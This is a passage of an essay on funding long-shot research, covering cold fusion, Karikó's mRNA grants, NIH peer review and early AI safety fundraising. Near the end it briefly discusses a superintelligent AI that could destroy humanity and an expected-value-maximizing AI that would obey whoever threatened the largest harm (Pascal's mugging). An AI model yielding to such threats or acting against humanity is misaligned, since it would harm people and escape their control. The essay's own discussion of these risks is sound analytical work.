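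At a workshop in 2021, ARPA-E had discussed trying first to establish one experiment that worked on demand, and considering a broader programme only if that succeeded. That is a good stopping rule, provided the agency sticks to it. ARPA-E does not appear to have published an overall result from the eight projects.

Curtis Berlinguette, who had worked on Google's project, later built a bench-top machine with colleagues at the University of British Columbia. It fires deuterium ions at a palladium target, where some fuse with deuterium already in the metal. Physicists have known since 1934 that such a beam can cause fusion. The machine's new feature is an electrochemical cell on the other side of the palladium that pushes in more deuterium. According to the university's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025), one volt loaded as much deuterium as 800 atmospheres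 of pressure would, and the fusion rate rose by 15% on average. The university says a private foundation and Canadian research funders supported the work.

The experiment, published in Nature in August 2025, shows that electrochemistry can increase the amount of fusion that a beam causes. It does not prove Pons and Fleischmann right, because they had no beam, as Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) points out, and their claim was about heat, whereas Berlinguette's team counted neutrons. The machine is also far from being a power source. Nature Asia puts its output at about a billionth of a watt for every 15 watts of input, so it would need about 168 successive 15% improvements to break even.

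Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues (2026) got a more surprising result with slower beams in *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*. Below a certain energy, the fusion rate stopped falling in both titanium and palladium, even though fusion should become extremely rare as the ions slow down. At the lowest energies, the rate was more than 10¹⁸ times the prediction for bare nuclei, but that prediction is so close to zero that the actual rate was still far too low for producing energy.

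That result weakens one of the 1989 panel's arguments, that nothing known about deuterium in solids suggested a metal would make fusion more likely, but it gives little support to the Utah claim. Even the slowest ions had thousands of times the energy of an atom at room temperature. When the team turned off the beam and left the electrochemical cell running, the signal dropped to background levels.

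### The reputation trap

The philosopher Huw Price thinks scientists were wrong to treat cold fusion as a closed subject after 1989. Price (2022) argues in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that the field fell into a "reputation trap". Anyone who takes a disreputable field seriously risks their own reputation, so few people check its claims. Other scientists ignore new positive results because the field is discredited. A US Navy scientist recalled that people who had tried working on cold fusion considered it "a career ender".

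Price argues that scientists who check a false claim lose some time and money, but if they ignore a true one, the world might miss a clean source of energy. He concludes that cold fusion deserved serious attention even if it was unlikely to be real, and suggests a 5% chance as a generous threshold.

The break-even chance of success depends on a project's cost and payoff, so no single threshold is right for every project. If cheap fusion power were worth $1 trillion, a $10 million project would need only a one-in-100,000 chance of delivering it. For that to happen, the effect must exist, the project must find it, and engineers must then make it useful. Suppose the project has a 10% chance of finding the effect if it exists, and engineers then have a 1% chance of making it useful. If the effect has a 5% chance of being real, the overall chance is one in 20,000 and the project is well worth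 funding, but if that 5% drops to 0.1%, the overall chance is one in a million and the project is not worth funding.

Price's critics mostly accepted his principle but thought the odds were far lower than he did. He bet several of them that at least one of two inventors would produce fairly convincing evidence of a working device within three years. Three physicists judged the bets in 2019 and he lost, though the judges were more open to the idea that the field deserved attention. His argument needs only a small chance of success, so the loss doesn't refute it. But it is a reason to be wary of his higher estimates, such as the 80% or more he later gave to a Japanese company's claims of unexplained heat.

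The argument interests Price partly because he co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats such as engineered pandemics and dangerous new technologies. While planning the centre with colleagues in 2012, he told the astronomer Martin Rees that some of these subjects seemed "a bit flakey". He argues that, like cold fusion, they involve speculation, little data and serious consequences if a warning is wrongly dismissed. Price wants scientists to require less evidence before paying attention when the stakes are high, just as a captain should steer clear of icebergs even when they are unlikely. He also wants them to stop using words such as "crank" to attack a person's reputation rather than their evidence.

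His argument is probably stronger for catastrophic risks than for cold fusion. If scientists overlook a source of energy, someone can still discover it later, but a catastrophe may be impossible to undo. Cold fusion also got its bad reputation largely because many laboratories had tested it and found nothing. A warning about a new technology can seem disreputable before anyone has tested it, and its bad reputation is then much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

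The main objection to Price is that most disreputable claims are false and checking them is expensive. He concedes that far more fringe ideas have come to nothing than have proved right. A thousand checks as expensive as Google's would cost $10 billion, more than the NSF's 2026 budget. Lowering the standard for high-stakes claims would also reward people for exaggerating what their discoveries could do. New Scientist argued in 2016 that there was still no compelling reason to expect cold fusion to work, and that private investors should take the risk.

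The prize Price suggested for the first reliable replication would avoid some of this expense, because the funder would pay only if somebody succeeded. But it would mainly help people who already had the money to do the experiments.

### Karikó's rejected grants

Messenger RNA, or mRNA, carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins. The Hungarian biochemist Katalin Karikó wanted to use it as a medicine, giving patients the mRNA for a protein they needed so that their own cells would make it. The University of Pennsylvania hired her in 1989 for a junior post without tenure.

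The Daily Pennsylvanian (2023), drawing on Karikó's memoir, reports that private funders, government agencies and the university's research foundation rejected all her grant applications in these early years. Scientists had reasons for doubt, since mRNA breaks down easily and every method of packaging it had drawbacks. Rockefeller University's profile *Katalin Karikó* suggests that reviewers may also have wondered how she could succeed at projects that large, experienced groups did not dare try.

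In 1995 the university demoted Karikó. Fortune (2023) reports that she was told to give up her research or accept a lower position and a pay cut, while the Rockefeller profile says she had run out of time to win promotion. Her grant record probably counted against her, since her department chair cared about "dollars per net square footage" of laboratory space, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Penn official once told Katalin Karikó she was ‘not of faculty quality’* (2023). When a university judges scientists by their grant money, one reviewer's doubts are more likely to come true, because a scientist without grants may lose the job she needs to prove the reviewer wrong.

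Karikó stayed, and in 1997 she met Drew Weissman, an immunologist who wanted to make an HIV vaccine. She made mRNA for an HIV protein, and they added it to immune cells in a dish. The cells produced plenty of the protein but also gave off strong inflammatory signals, which could have made a treatment dangerous. Karikó and Weissman then noticed that one natural type of RNA, which contained many chemically modified building blocks, did not provoke this reaction. When they replaced the building block uridine with a similar molecule, pseudouridine, most of the inflammation disappeared.

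They published the discovery in 2005 and expected conference invitations but received none. In 2008 they reported that the modified mRNA also made cells produce more protein, and that both benefits also appeared in mice. The next year the university refused to give Karikó back her old rank.

Other scientists eventually saw the value of the work. A Harvard researcher used modified mRNA to turn adult cells into stem cells, which helped launch Moderna in 2010. Several laboratories developed tiny fatty particles that could carry mRNA safely into the body. Karikó joined the German company BioNTech in 2013. When Covid-19 arrived, Moderna produced a vaccine with unprecedented speed, as did BioNTech and its partner Pfizer. According to Penn Medicine, both vaccines use technology licensed from the university. Karikó and Weissman won the Nobel Prize in 2023.

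The reviewers of the early 1990s may have estimated Karikó's odds correctly. Nobody knew how to prevent the inflammation until 2005. She wanted to replace missing proteins, while the greatest benefit so far has come from vaccines. Even so, a $500,000 grant with a 0.1% chance of success breaks even if success is worth $500 million, and a new class of medicines could be worth far more. But to show that the reviewers were mistaken, someone would have to compare her applications with the ones they funded, since other applicants were also promising new medicines.

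Reviewers at the time could have seen that mRNA, unlike cold fusion, had a clearly demonstrated effect. Karikó and a colleague had already used it to get human cells to make large amounts of working protein, and other laboratories had produced foreign proteins in rodents by injecting it. The doubts were about turning mRNA into a medicine, whereas with cold fusion reviewers doubted that there was any effect at all.

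### The mRNA cuts of 2025

On 5 August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The projects belonged to BARDA, the HHS agency for developing defences against pandemics and biological attacks. HHS ended contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, rejected or cancelled proposals from Pfizer, Sanofi and others, and ruled out new mRNA projects at BARDA. Other uses of mRNA in the department could continue.

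Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He promised to move the money to safer vaccines that would keep working as viruses mutate, and HHS gave whole-virus vaccines as an example. Kennedy therefore named what he considered a better use for the money, which many people who call for cuts do not. But HHS included no figures in its announcement to show that the alternatives would be safer or more effective.

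Scientists rejected both of his reasons. Rosen reports in *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* that they called the safety and efficacy concerns factually incorrect and feared that the cuts would also harm related fields. Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, told AJMC that the vaccines were "remarkably safe and effective" and that the decision could leave the country vulnerable in a pandemic. Peter Hotez, another vaccine scientist, warned that companies and researchers might no longer be able to count on federal support for new medical technology.

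Kennedy had a point about infection, since protection against catching Covid fades and new variants can partly evade it. But the vaccines have been much better at preventing severe illness and death. Whole-virus vaccines have trouble with mutation too, which is why manufacturers update flu vaccines every year. For an agency that prepares for pandemics, the main attraction of mRNA is that manufacturers can design a vaccine soon after learning a new virus's genetic sequence. Kennedy did not address that benefit in his argument about Covid and flu.

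HHS also let some late-stage contracts finish "to preserve prior taxpayer investment". A low remaining cost would have been a better reason to finish them, but only if the vaccines might work, and Kennedy had just denied that they could. Politics probably mattered too. The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025) describes months of pressure from anti-vaccine activists before the announcement.

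### The cases nobody remembers

Price supports his argument with a list of scientists whose colleagues dismissed them before they won Nobel Prizes, such as Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who showed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. Karikó would fit well on his list. Writing in Nature about Google's project, Philip Ball noted that some sceptics instead group cold fusion with N-rays, an imaginary form of radiation from 1903, and polywater, a supposed new form of water from the 1960s.

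Neither list shows how often reviewers are wrong. Suppose they have rejected ten ideas that later proved as important as mRNA vaccines. The list of those ten would be the same whether reviewers had rejected a thousand ideas in total, an error rate of 1%, or a million, an error rate of 0.001%. As with LIGO, people remember the ten because they succeeded. They remember cold fusion because it failed so publicly, but hardly anyone remembers the ordinary rejected proposals that would have led nowhere.

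Some mistaken rejections also go unnoticed. Historians know about Karikó's rejected grants because she kept working without them. One colleague paid her salary, another persuaded his department to hire her, and Weissman was good at raising money. If she had given up in 1995 and nobody else had solved the inflammation problem, her applications would look like thousands of other rejected ones. Famous cases can therefore make rejected ideas seem more promising than they usually are, while leaving out good ideas that were abandoned for lack of money. To measure how often reviewers are wrong, researchers have to track a full set of proposals, including the rejected ones.

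## How well funders predict which research will succeed

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, has the closest thing to such a full record, though researchers have mostly been able to study only the proposals it funded. About 200 committees of scientists score the applications. NIH converts the scores into percentiles, so a proposal at percentile 5 is in the top 5% of those its committee reviewed that year. It then generally funds proposals in rank order until the money runs out. In 2013 it funded 14% of applications.

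### What NIH scores predict

In 2015 two economists, from Harvard and Boston University, compared the scores reviewers gave 137,215 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 with what the grants produced. A score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents that drew on the work. The economists compared grants from the same committee and year and controlled for each applicant's publications, experience, past grants and institution, so the reviewers were not just rewarding famous names. The scores were most useful for identifying exceptional work, since a score ten points worse was associated with 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1%.

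Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the scores were much less predictive. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If someone picked one grant at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 334 produced no citations.

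Both analyses can be right, because a score can help predict averages and still be nearly useless for choosing between two grants. In the top group, a score ten points worse went with about 96 fewer citations, which is a lot when the average grant in the full data earned 291. But the standard deviation was 574, so luck and other differences would outweigh the score in most comparisons of two grants. If a funder compared two groups of 1,000 grants whose scores were ten points apart, the better-scored group would almost certainly have more citations on average. Fang and his colleagues also gave reviewers a harder test by leaving out the worse scores, since it is easier to tell a strong proposal from a flawed one than to rank two strong ones.

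Neither analysis shows what the rejected proposals would have achieved. The economists thought it unlikely that NIH was systematically turning away the best ideas, since better scores went with better results among the grants it funded. The exception was the roughly 1% of grants with scores worse than 50, which did better than expected from their scores. NIH staff had presumably chosen to fund these out of order for some reason, so their results are weak evidence about the typical rejected proposal.

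A more basic problem with using these scores in the low-odds argument is that they aren't estimates of the odds of success. NIH reviewers consider a project's importance, methods and originality, as well as the scientist and the laboratory. A mediocre score could mean that the project is important but will probably fail, or that it will probably succeed but matters little. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers (2021), in *Funding Risky Research*, add that a single number doesn't show how unsure the reviewer is, which is a large part of what a funder needs to know about a long shot.

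### Are reviewers too hard on unusual ideas?

Many scientists believe that reviewers are consistently biased against unusual or risky projects. Such a bias would persist over thousands of grants, whereas random errors would mostly cancel out.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested whether reviewers' expertise biased their scores at an American medical school. Each of 142 reviewers scored 15 proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150 on endocrine disease, without knowing who had written them. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of about one point on a ten-point scale between the closest and most distant reviewers. Because the assignment was random, this difference was due to the reviewers' expertise rather than the proposals' quality.

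Experts most likely score proposals lower because they notice more flaws. Boudreau and his co-authors thought the experts' rankings were more meaningful than those of larger, less expert groups, so funders should not ignore the harsher reviewers. They should instead compare an expert's score with the scores that expert gave other proposals, because a specialist's 6 may reflect the same opinion as an outsider's 7.

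The team measured novelty by counting pairs of medical keywords in a proposal that had never appeared together in a published paper. The most novel fifth of proposals received markedly lower scores, although a little more novelty helped at lower levels. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on expertise because researchers cannot randomly assign novelty to proposals. Without statistical adjustments for the topic, the author's record and the proposal's format, the penalty was small and could have been due to chance. The team also could not rule out that very novel projects turn out worse on average.

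An earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), reports that reviewers' doubts about feasibility could explain only a minority of the novelty penalty. If so, a funder who treats an unusual proposal's low score as a forecast of failure is probably reading too much into it.

Discussion among reviewers may make them harsher. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, ran two experiments with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw invented scores attributed to other experts and could then change their own. Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores lowered theirs by an average of 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45.

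Suppose one reviewer gives a proposal 3 and another gives it 7. If each sees the other's score and reacts in this way, their average falls from 5 to about 4.85. This small drop could matter to a proposal near the cut-off, but it affects only proposals that divide reviewers. The true effect may also be smaller. Only reviewers who began with middling scores could have seen either higher or lower ones, and in the simplest comparison of those reviewers the figures were 0.63 and 0.56, though the gap widened again after adjustments. No one knows whether the original or revised scores were closer to the truth.

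These experiments involved awards of $50,000 at most. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied decisions with much more at stake. They used data on 103,164 cycles of NIH grants between 1980 and 2015 to test whether scientists who had taken more risks were less likely to get their grants renewed. There is no agreed way to measure risk in science, so they used four measures and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

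| Measure of risk | Drop in renewal rate, percentage points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that were big hits or complete flops | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Papers that disrupted earlier work instead of building on it | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| A change of direction from the scientist's own past research | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| Distance from what others in the field were studying | 4.0 | 9.5% |

The penalty was larger for new investigators. Novelty, however, was associated with higher renewal rates, the opposite of what the medical school experiment suggests. Azoulay and Greenblatt take this as a sign that novelty and risk are different, which seems right, since a scientist can try a well-known idea that will probably fail or a new one that will probably work.

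Some of the penalty may be sensible. A funder who pays for research in stages is supposed to stop after bad results, and some risky grants had produced bad results by the time they came up for renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt accept this but suspect that reviewers go too far, partly because patents cited papers from renewed risky NIH grants more often than papers from renewed safer ones. This is some evidence for their view, but it doesn't show how well a more lenient committee would do, because the grants it would add are the risky ones that just missed renewal.

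Early evaluation may also put risky projects at a disadvantage. Franzoni and colleagues describe research by Wang and others showing that highly novel papers are less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited 1% in their first three years, but nearly twice as likely after 15 years. A committee deciding on a renewal after three or four years will therefore tend to see the disadvantages of novelty before its benefits. The studies of NIH scores are also partly limited by short follow-up, since they stopped counting citations in 2013 and included grants from as late as 2008.

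The same authors obtained reviews of a proposal that Katalin Karikó sent to NIH in 2007, two years after she and Drew Weissman had published a way to keep mRNA from triggering inflammation. The reviewers placed it in the bottom half, so the committee never discussed it. Two reviewers called the work novel, and the third complained that it wasn't novel enough. One reviewer warned of a "high likelihood, that these experiments, especially in vivo, will not work".

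The reviewer may have been right about the proposed experiments, which were about treating strokes. The success of mRNA vaccines against Covid doesn't show that those experiments would have worked. But a funder who took the comment as a judgment on mRNA in general would have been badly wrong.

### Paying for people who might fail

If reviewers can't forecast results well, a funder could choose good scientists and let them decide what to try. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American non-profit, does roughly this. It appoints scientists for five years, usually renews their appointments at least once, and lets them change projects freely. It is lenient about failure at the first review, and it gives scientists who lose their appointment two more years of funding while they look for other support.

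*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared HHMI's scientists with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The HHMI group published 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the most cited 1%. Their papers' keywords were also more novel and changed more after their appointment, which suggests they were exploring new subjects. The HHMI sample was small, with 73 life scientists whom HHMI began supporting between 1993 and 1995 and whom the researchers followed until 2006, according to the website Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009).

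The HHMI scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than anything they had written before their appointment. The researchers treat this as evidence that the scientists were taking bigger risks and were not simply rising stars. But the scientists published 39% more papers overall, so the share that flopped hardly changed, which weakens this evidence. The extra hits and new subjects are stronger evidence of greater risk-taking.

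The main limit on the comparison is that HHMI did not choose its scientists by lottery. The researchers matched the groups on observable achievements, but HHMI's selectors may have spotted promise that doesn't appear in a publication record. HHMI scientists may also have had more money, more prestige and better students. The study is therefore stronger evidence for HHMI's program as a whole than for its tolerance of failure in particular.

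Long, generous grants don't always have this effect. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) studied grants from the European Research Council (ERC), which set out to fund risky work, and found no significant increase in risk-taking among established scientists who won one. Early-career winners took more risks than applicants rejected in the final stage, but partly because the rejected applicants became more cautious, perhaps having concluded that risk isn't rewarded.

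### Stopping early

ARPA-E, the energy agency that funded the cold fusion teams, takes more chances when it selects projects and then manages them closely. According to Physics Today, its staff can end a project that isn't progressing. They can also shrink or extend one. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, studied how staff used these powers, drawing on the agency's internal data. Staff often changed projects, especially their timetables, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that staff had cut back were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts.

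That pattern fits with staff being able to recognise weak projects, but it would also appear if cuts damaged good projects by disrupting them halfway through. Nobody can observe what a project would have done without the cuts. The measured results are also short-term, so they are a poor way to judge an agency that wants to transform energy technology.

ARPA-E's approach conflicts somewhat with HHMI's. Economic theory by Gustavo Manso, who co-wrote the HHMI study, suggests that people explore more if the funder promises to keep supporting them after early failures, even when dropping them would by then be the efficient choice. Scientists who expect staged funding to end after poor early results may therefore propose safer projects. A funder can reduce this problem by ending the project but continuing to support the scientist. HHMI's scientists could abandon a bad idea without losing their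 salaries, whereas losing an NIH grant can close a laboratory.

Most agencies average their reviewers' scores or ask for a consensus, which favours proposals that nobody dislikes. In another paper, Goldstein and Kearney show that ARPA-E's programme directors instead tend to fund proposals that divide reviewers, without significantly worse short-term performance. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader found that scientists also prefer projects with more disagreement among reviewers, especially when they know the subject well. Applying that preference to NIH-style reviews would change marginal funding decisions for about 10% of projects. But this is evidence of scientists' preferences, and the projects they prefer might not do better.

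### Drawing lots

As a simpler response to unreliable scores, Fang and colleagues proposed that reviewers pick out the best 20% of proposals and that NIH choose among them at random or according to its own priorities. The Health Research Council of New Zealand was already using a lottery for its Explorer Grants.

If NIH could afford half of those top proposals and chose them by score, a proposal that would end up in the more cited half would have a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery. The lottery's disadvantage is larger when measured in citations. The best-scored half would have an average score of about 5, and a random half about 10. By the economists' adjusted estimate, each point is worth about 1.6% of a grant's citations, so the lottery would lose roughly 8%. The loss could be greater, because scores are most informative at the very top. NIH could avoid some of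 it by funding the few best-scored proposals outright and choosing the rest by lottery.

*Research Funding*, which argues for a lottery at greater length, calls NIH's system inadequate for deciding which applications to fund. That criticism goes too far if it covers the initial sorting of applications, which the lottery would keep. Reviewers would still have to read every application, so a lottery would save time mainly by shortening arguments over the strongest proposals.

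A lottery held after the initial sorting might also do little for risky research, because the sorting may already have rejected many of the scientists who do it. In another study that Franzoni and colleagues describe, young scientists with a history of highly novel papers were less likely to win ERC grants, and most of the penalty came in the first round, when panels skimmed a short summary and a CV.

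### Asking a machine for the odds

A funder could also ask an AI language model for the probability that a project will succeed. To find out whether the model beats experts, the funder should give both the same proposals and score their probabilities once the results are in. The results must come after the model's training, because otherwise its training data may include them. A model trained mostly on published papers may also overestimate the chance of success, since scientists often leave failed experiments unpublished. Even a model that predicted single experiments well might do poorly on whole fields, and this would be harder to check because funders have supported few fields for long enough to know how they turned out.

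### What "unlikely to work" is worth

When a reviewer says that a small project is unlikely to work, the reviewer's reason matters more than the prediction. Suppose 10% of similar projects succeed, and reviewers make a vague comment of this kind about 60% of the failures and 50% of the successes. The funder should then lower their estimate of the chance of success only from 10% to about 8.5%. If the grant costs $500,000 and success would be worth $10 million, the project is worth funding at any chance above 5%, so the comment should not change the decision.

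A specific objection, such as an error in a calculation or a proposed dose that would kill the mice, can be much more informative. If reviewers find flaws that serious in 30% of the failures and only 1% of the successes, the chance of success drops from 10% to about 0.4%, and the funder should reject the proposal. These percentages are invented, but a funder could estimate real ones by keeping reviewers' comments and comparing them with the results.

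The NIH evidence doesn't show how well experts judge whole fields. NIH ranks each proposal against others that the same committee reviewed, so a committee could rank its proposals perfectly even if the whole field was a waste of money, or far more promising than anyone realised. Asking more experts may not help much, because people who trained in the same subject often share assumptions. Agreement among ten of them is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who reached their views independently.

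Mistakes about a field are also harder to correct. If NIH wrongly rejects one stroke proposal, another laboratory may get money for something similar and show that the reviewers were wrong. But if a funder stops supporting the whole field, there may be no laboratory left to do so. This is a good reason to keep a few small grants going, preferably for approaches that don't share the weakness the experts identified.

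Experts judging a field may have far more evidence than a reviewer with a 12-page proposal. The panels on machine translation and cold fusion, for example, had results from many laboratories. But such results come from existing methods, so experts can't infer much from them about methods that nobody has invented.

A funder can separate these questions by asking a panel for the probability that current methods will reach the goal within the next grant period and the probability that any method will reach it within, say, 30 years. If the panel answers 1% and 40%, the funder has good reason to cut spending on the current methods but not to abandon the field.

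## AI safety and the dispute over tiny probabilities, from 2007

The people who first raised money for AI safety research could not have given such a panel much evidence, because the machines that worried them did not exist and almost nobody else was studying the problem. Their main organisation was the Singularity Institute, a small American charity that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, had co-founded in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

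The institute expected somebody to build a machine far more intelligent than people, and thought the machine would probably destroy humanity unless its designers gave it goals compatible with human ones. The institute wanted to work out in advance how to give a machine such goals. Its 2009 budget was $541,080, and late in 2011 it was trying to raise another $100,000. *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011) describes its plan to present existential risk reduction as "optimal philanthropy". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

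### Seven percent, or any chance at all

Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute, told its 2009 conference how likely she thought current work was to save the world. She gave an 80% chance that such an AI would eventually arrive, an 80% chance that it would kill everyone if nobody had built safeguards, a 40% chance that people would manage to build them, and a 30% chance that the work already under way would be the reason they managed. These multiply to a little under 8%, which her slide gave as 7%. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting on the talk, guessed that 7% was the chance of the world ending, which is a much more modest claim.

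All four figures were guesses, and the 30% is the hardest to believe. In *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*, an online exchange about the talk, a critic asked what donor could be that confident of having picked the organisation that human survival depended on. Salamon also estimated that each dollar would save about eight lives, but she later lowered that estimate and said she would not call any particular calculation robust.

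Even so, 7% is not a tiny probability. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, often heard other supporters argue that the institute's goal was important enough to justify donations even if the chance of success was tiny. Anyone who accepts this argument has no reason to ask whether the research is any good.

### The mugger's offer

Yudkowsky had already described what is wrong with such reasoning in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside the universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes in it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, the expected number of deaths from refusing is *p* × 3↑↑↑↑3. That number is enormous even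 if *p* is so small that the zeros after its decimal point would fill a Bible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was thinking about how to program an AI, not how to raise money. One way to make Occam's razor precise is to give each hypothesis a prior probability of about 2⁻ᵏ, where *k* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. But a very short program can describe a very large number, so the stakes in a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. An AI that used these priors to maximize expected value would therefore obey whoever threatened the largest harm.

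The stranger might instead kill those people because you paid, but that possibility cancels out the threat only if the two are almost exactly equally likely, because any difference in probability gets multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky had no solution, but said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the problem with numbers that people can follow. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain in happy days is

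10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99,

so he hands over the wallet.

Earlier in the conversation, the mugger offers to repay 2,000 times the money in the wallet, and Pascal answers that he finds this much less likely than a tenfold repayment. This reply works if the probability of a promise falls at least as fast as its size grows, because the mugger then gains nothing by raising his offer. Pascal loses because he later states a single probability that covers any promise, however large, and because he has agreed that every extra happy day is worth as much as the last. If he had put an upper limit on how good any outcome could be, the mugger would eventually have been unable to make his offer much better.

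### Karnofsky's adjustment

Karnofsky proposed a different defence in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He objected to multiplying a few guesses together and treating the product as the expected value, because an unusually high estimate is often high by mistake. He did not object to seeking the highest expected value.

Karnofsky gave the example of a website that ranks beers by their reviews. It adds ten imaginary reviews with an average score of 3.66 to each beer's real ones. A beer with a single five-star review therefore scores about 3.8, while one with a hundred five-star reviews scores about 4.9. He wanted donors to judge charities in the same way, starting with an estimate of what an ordinary donation achieves and adjusting it only as far as the evidence justifies.

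Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. Let zero be the value of an average project, and suppose that the true values of projects follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation *s*₀. Somebody estimates that a particular project is worth *X*, and the error in that estimate is also normally distributed, with standard deviation *s*ₑ. The best guess is an average of zero and *X*, each weighted by one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation). That simplifies to

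*X* × *s*₀² / (*s*₀² + *s*ₑ²).

The table shows some results when *s*₀ is 1.

| Estimate (*X*) | Error (*s*ₑ) | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

In the last three rows the error is as large as the estimate, which is how Karnofsky represents a mugger's claim. The formula then becomes *X*/(*X*² + 1), so a larger claim is worth less. People who try to be cautious often apply a much weaker discount. For example, they assume a 99.99% chance that an estimate is worthless and multiply it by 0.0001. An estimate of a billion is still worth 100,000 after that discount, whereas Karnofsky's formula reduces it to about a billionth.

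He had some evidence that high estimates deserve suspicion. In *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, he reported that GiveWell had found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness figures for aid. If professionals make such mistakes about existing health programmes, estimates for a technology that nobody has built are probably worse.

### Where the prior comes from

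Toby Ord, a philosopher and founder of a group that encourages giving to effective charities, replied in the comments. He agreed that donors should adjust rough estimates, but denied that a normal distribution was right for cases like the mugger's.

This objection is serious because, under a normal distribution, a project ten standard deviations better than average is about 10²² times rarer than an average one. People who use the formula therefore assume from the start that enormously valuable projects practically don't exist, and then conclude that anyone who claims to have found one is mistaken.

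Other assumptions give very different results. Suppose that one project in a thousand is worth a million times as much as an ordinary one, and that a rough assessment selects half of these exceptional projects and 5% of the others. A selected project has about a 1% chance of being exceptional, so its expected value is about 10,000 times that of an ordinary project. Karnofsky also allowed for a log-normal distribution, in which the values of projects differ by multiples. If a typical project is within a factor of ten of the median, and an estimate of a million times the median could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, the adjusted estimate is about four times the median.

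The same sort of evidence can make a project look worthless, fairly good or astonishingly good, depending on how common exceptional projects are. Nobody has data that could establish how common they are in AI safety. Karnofsky admitted that he could not state the right prior for charities either, and he preferred judgement to a formula that left out most of what he knew. Relying on judgement may produce better decisions, but it makes them harder for others to check.

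His argument is strongest against people who don't ask how reliable an estimate is. He has since agreed that the adjustment doesn't rule out charities that work on existential risk. He thinks it defeats the case for a charity that relies on the size of the stakes without a strong argument that the charity can affect them.

### The critique of the institute

Karnofsky thought the Singularity Institute was in that position. He believed that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at them (GiveWell 2010), but he doubted that the institute's research would help.

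In his 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky argued that even if the institute built an AI with goals it believed it had proved safe, and a hundred brilliant people checked the proof, the chance of catastrophe would still exceed 90%. He reasoned that nobody would have tested the theory by experiment, and a mistake anywhere in it could be fatal.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, shows the best route but leaves the driving to the user. He contrasted tools with agents, which carry out the actions they choose. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, and thought it might then help people solve the safety problem better than any theory written beforehand.

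Finally, Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's ideas about safe and unsafe goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. In a 2011 conversation, he had compared the work to designing Facebook before the internet existed (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who gave money to the institute, replied that he put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster at 10% or more. He said he felt like a man with a terminal disease, for whom trying to find a cure was better than doing nothing. Amodei, who was also on the call, worried that people who understood the problem so poorly might make it worse, like amateurs who set off a bomb while trying to defuse it.

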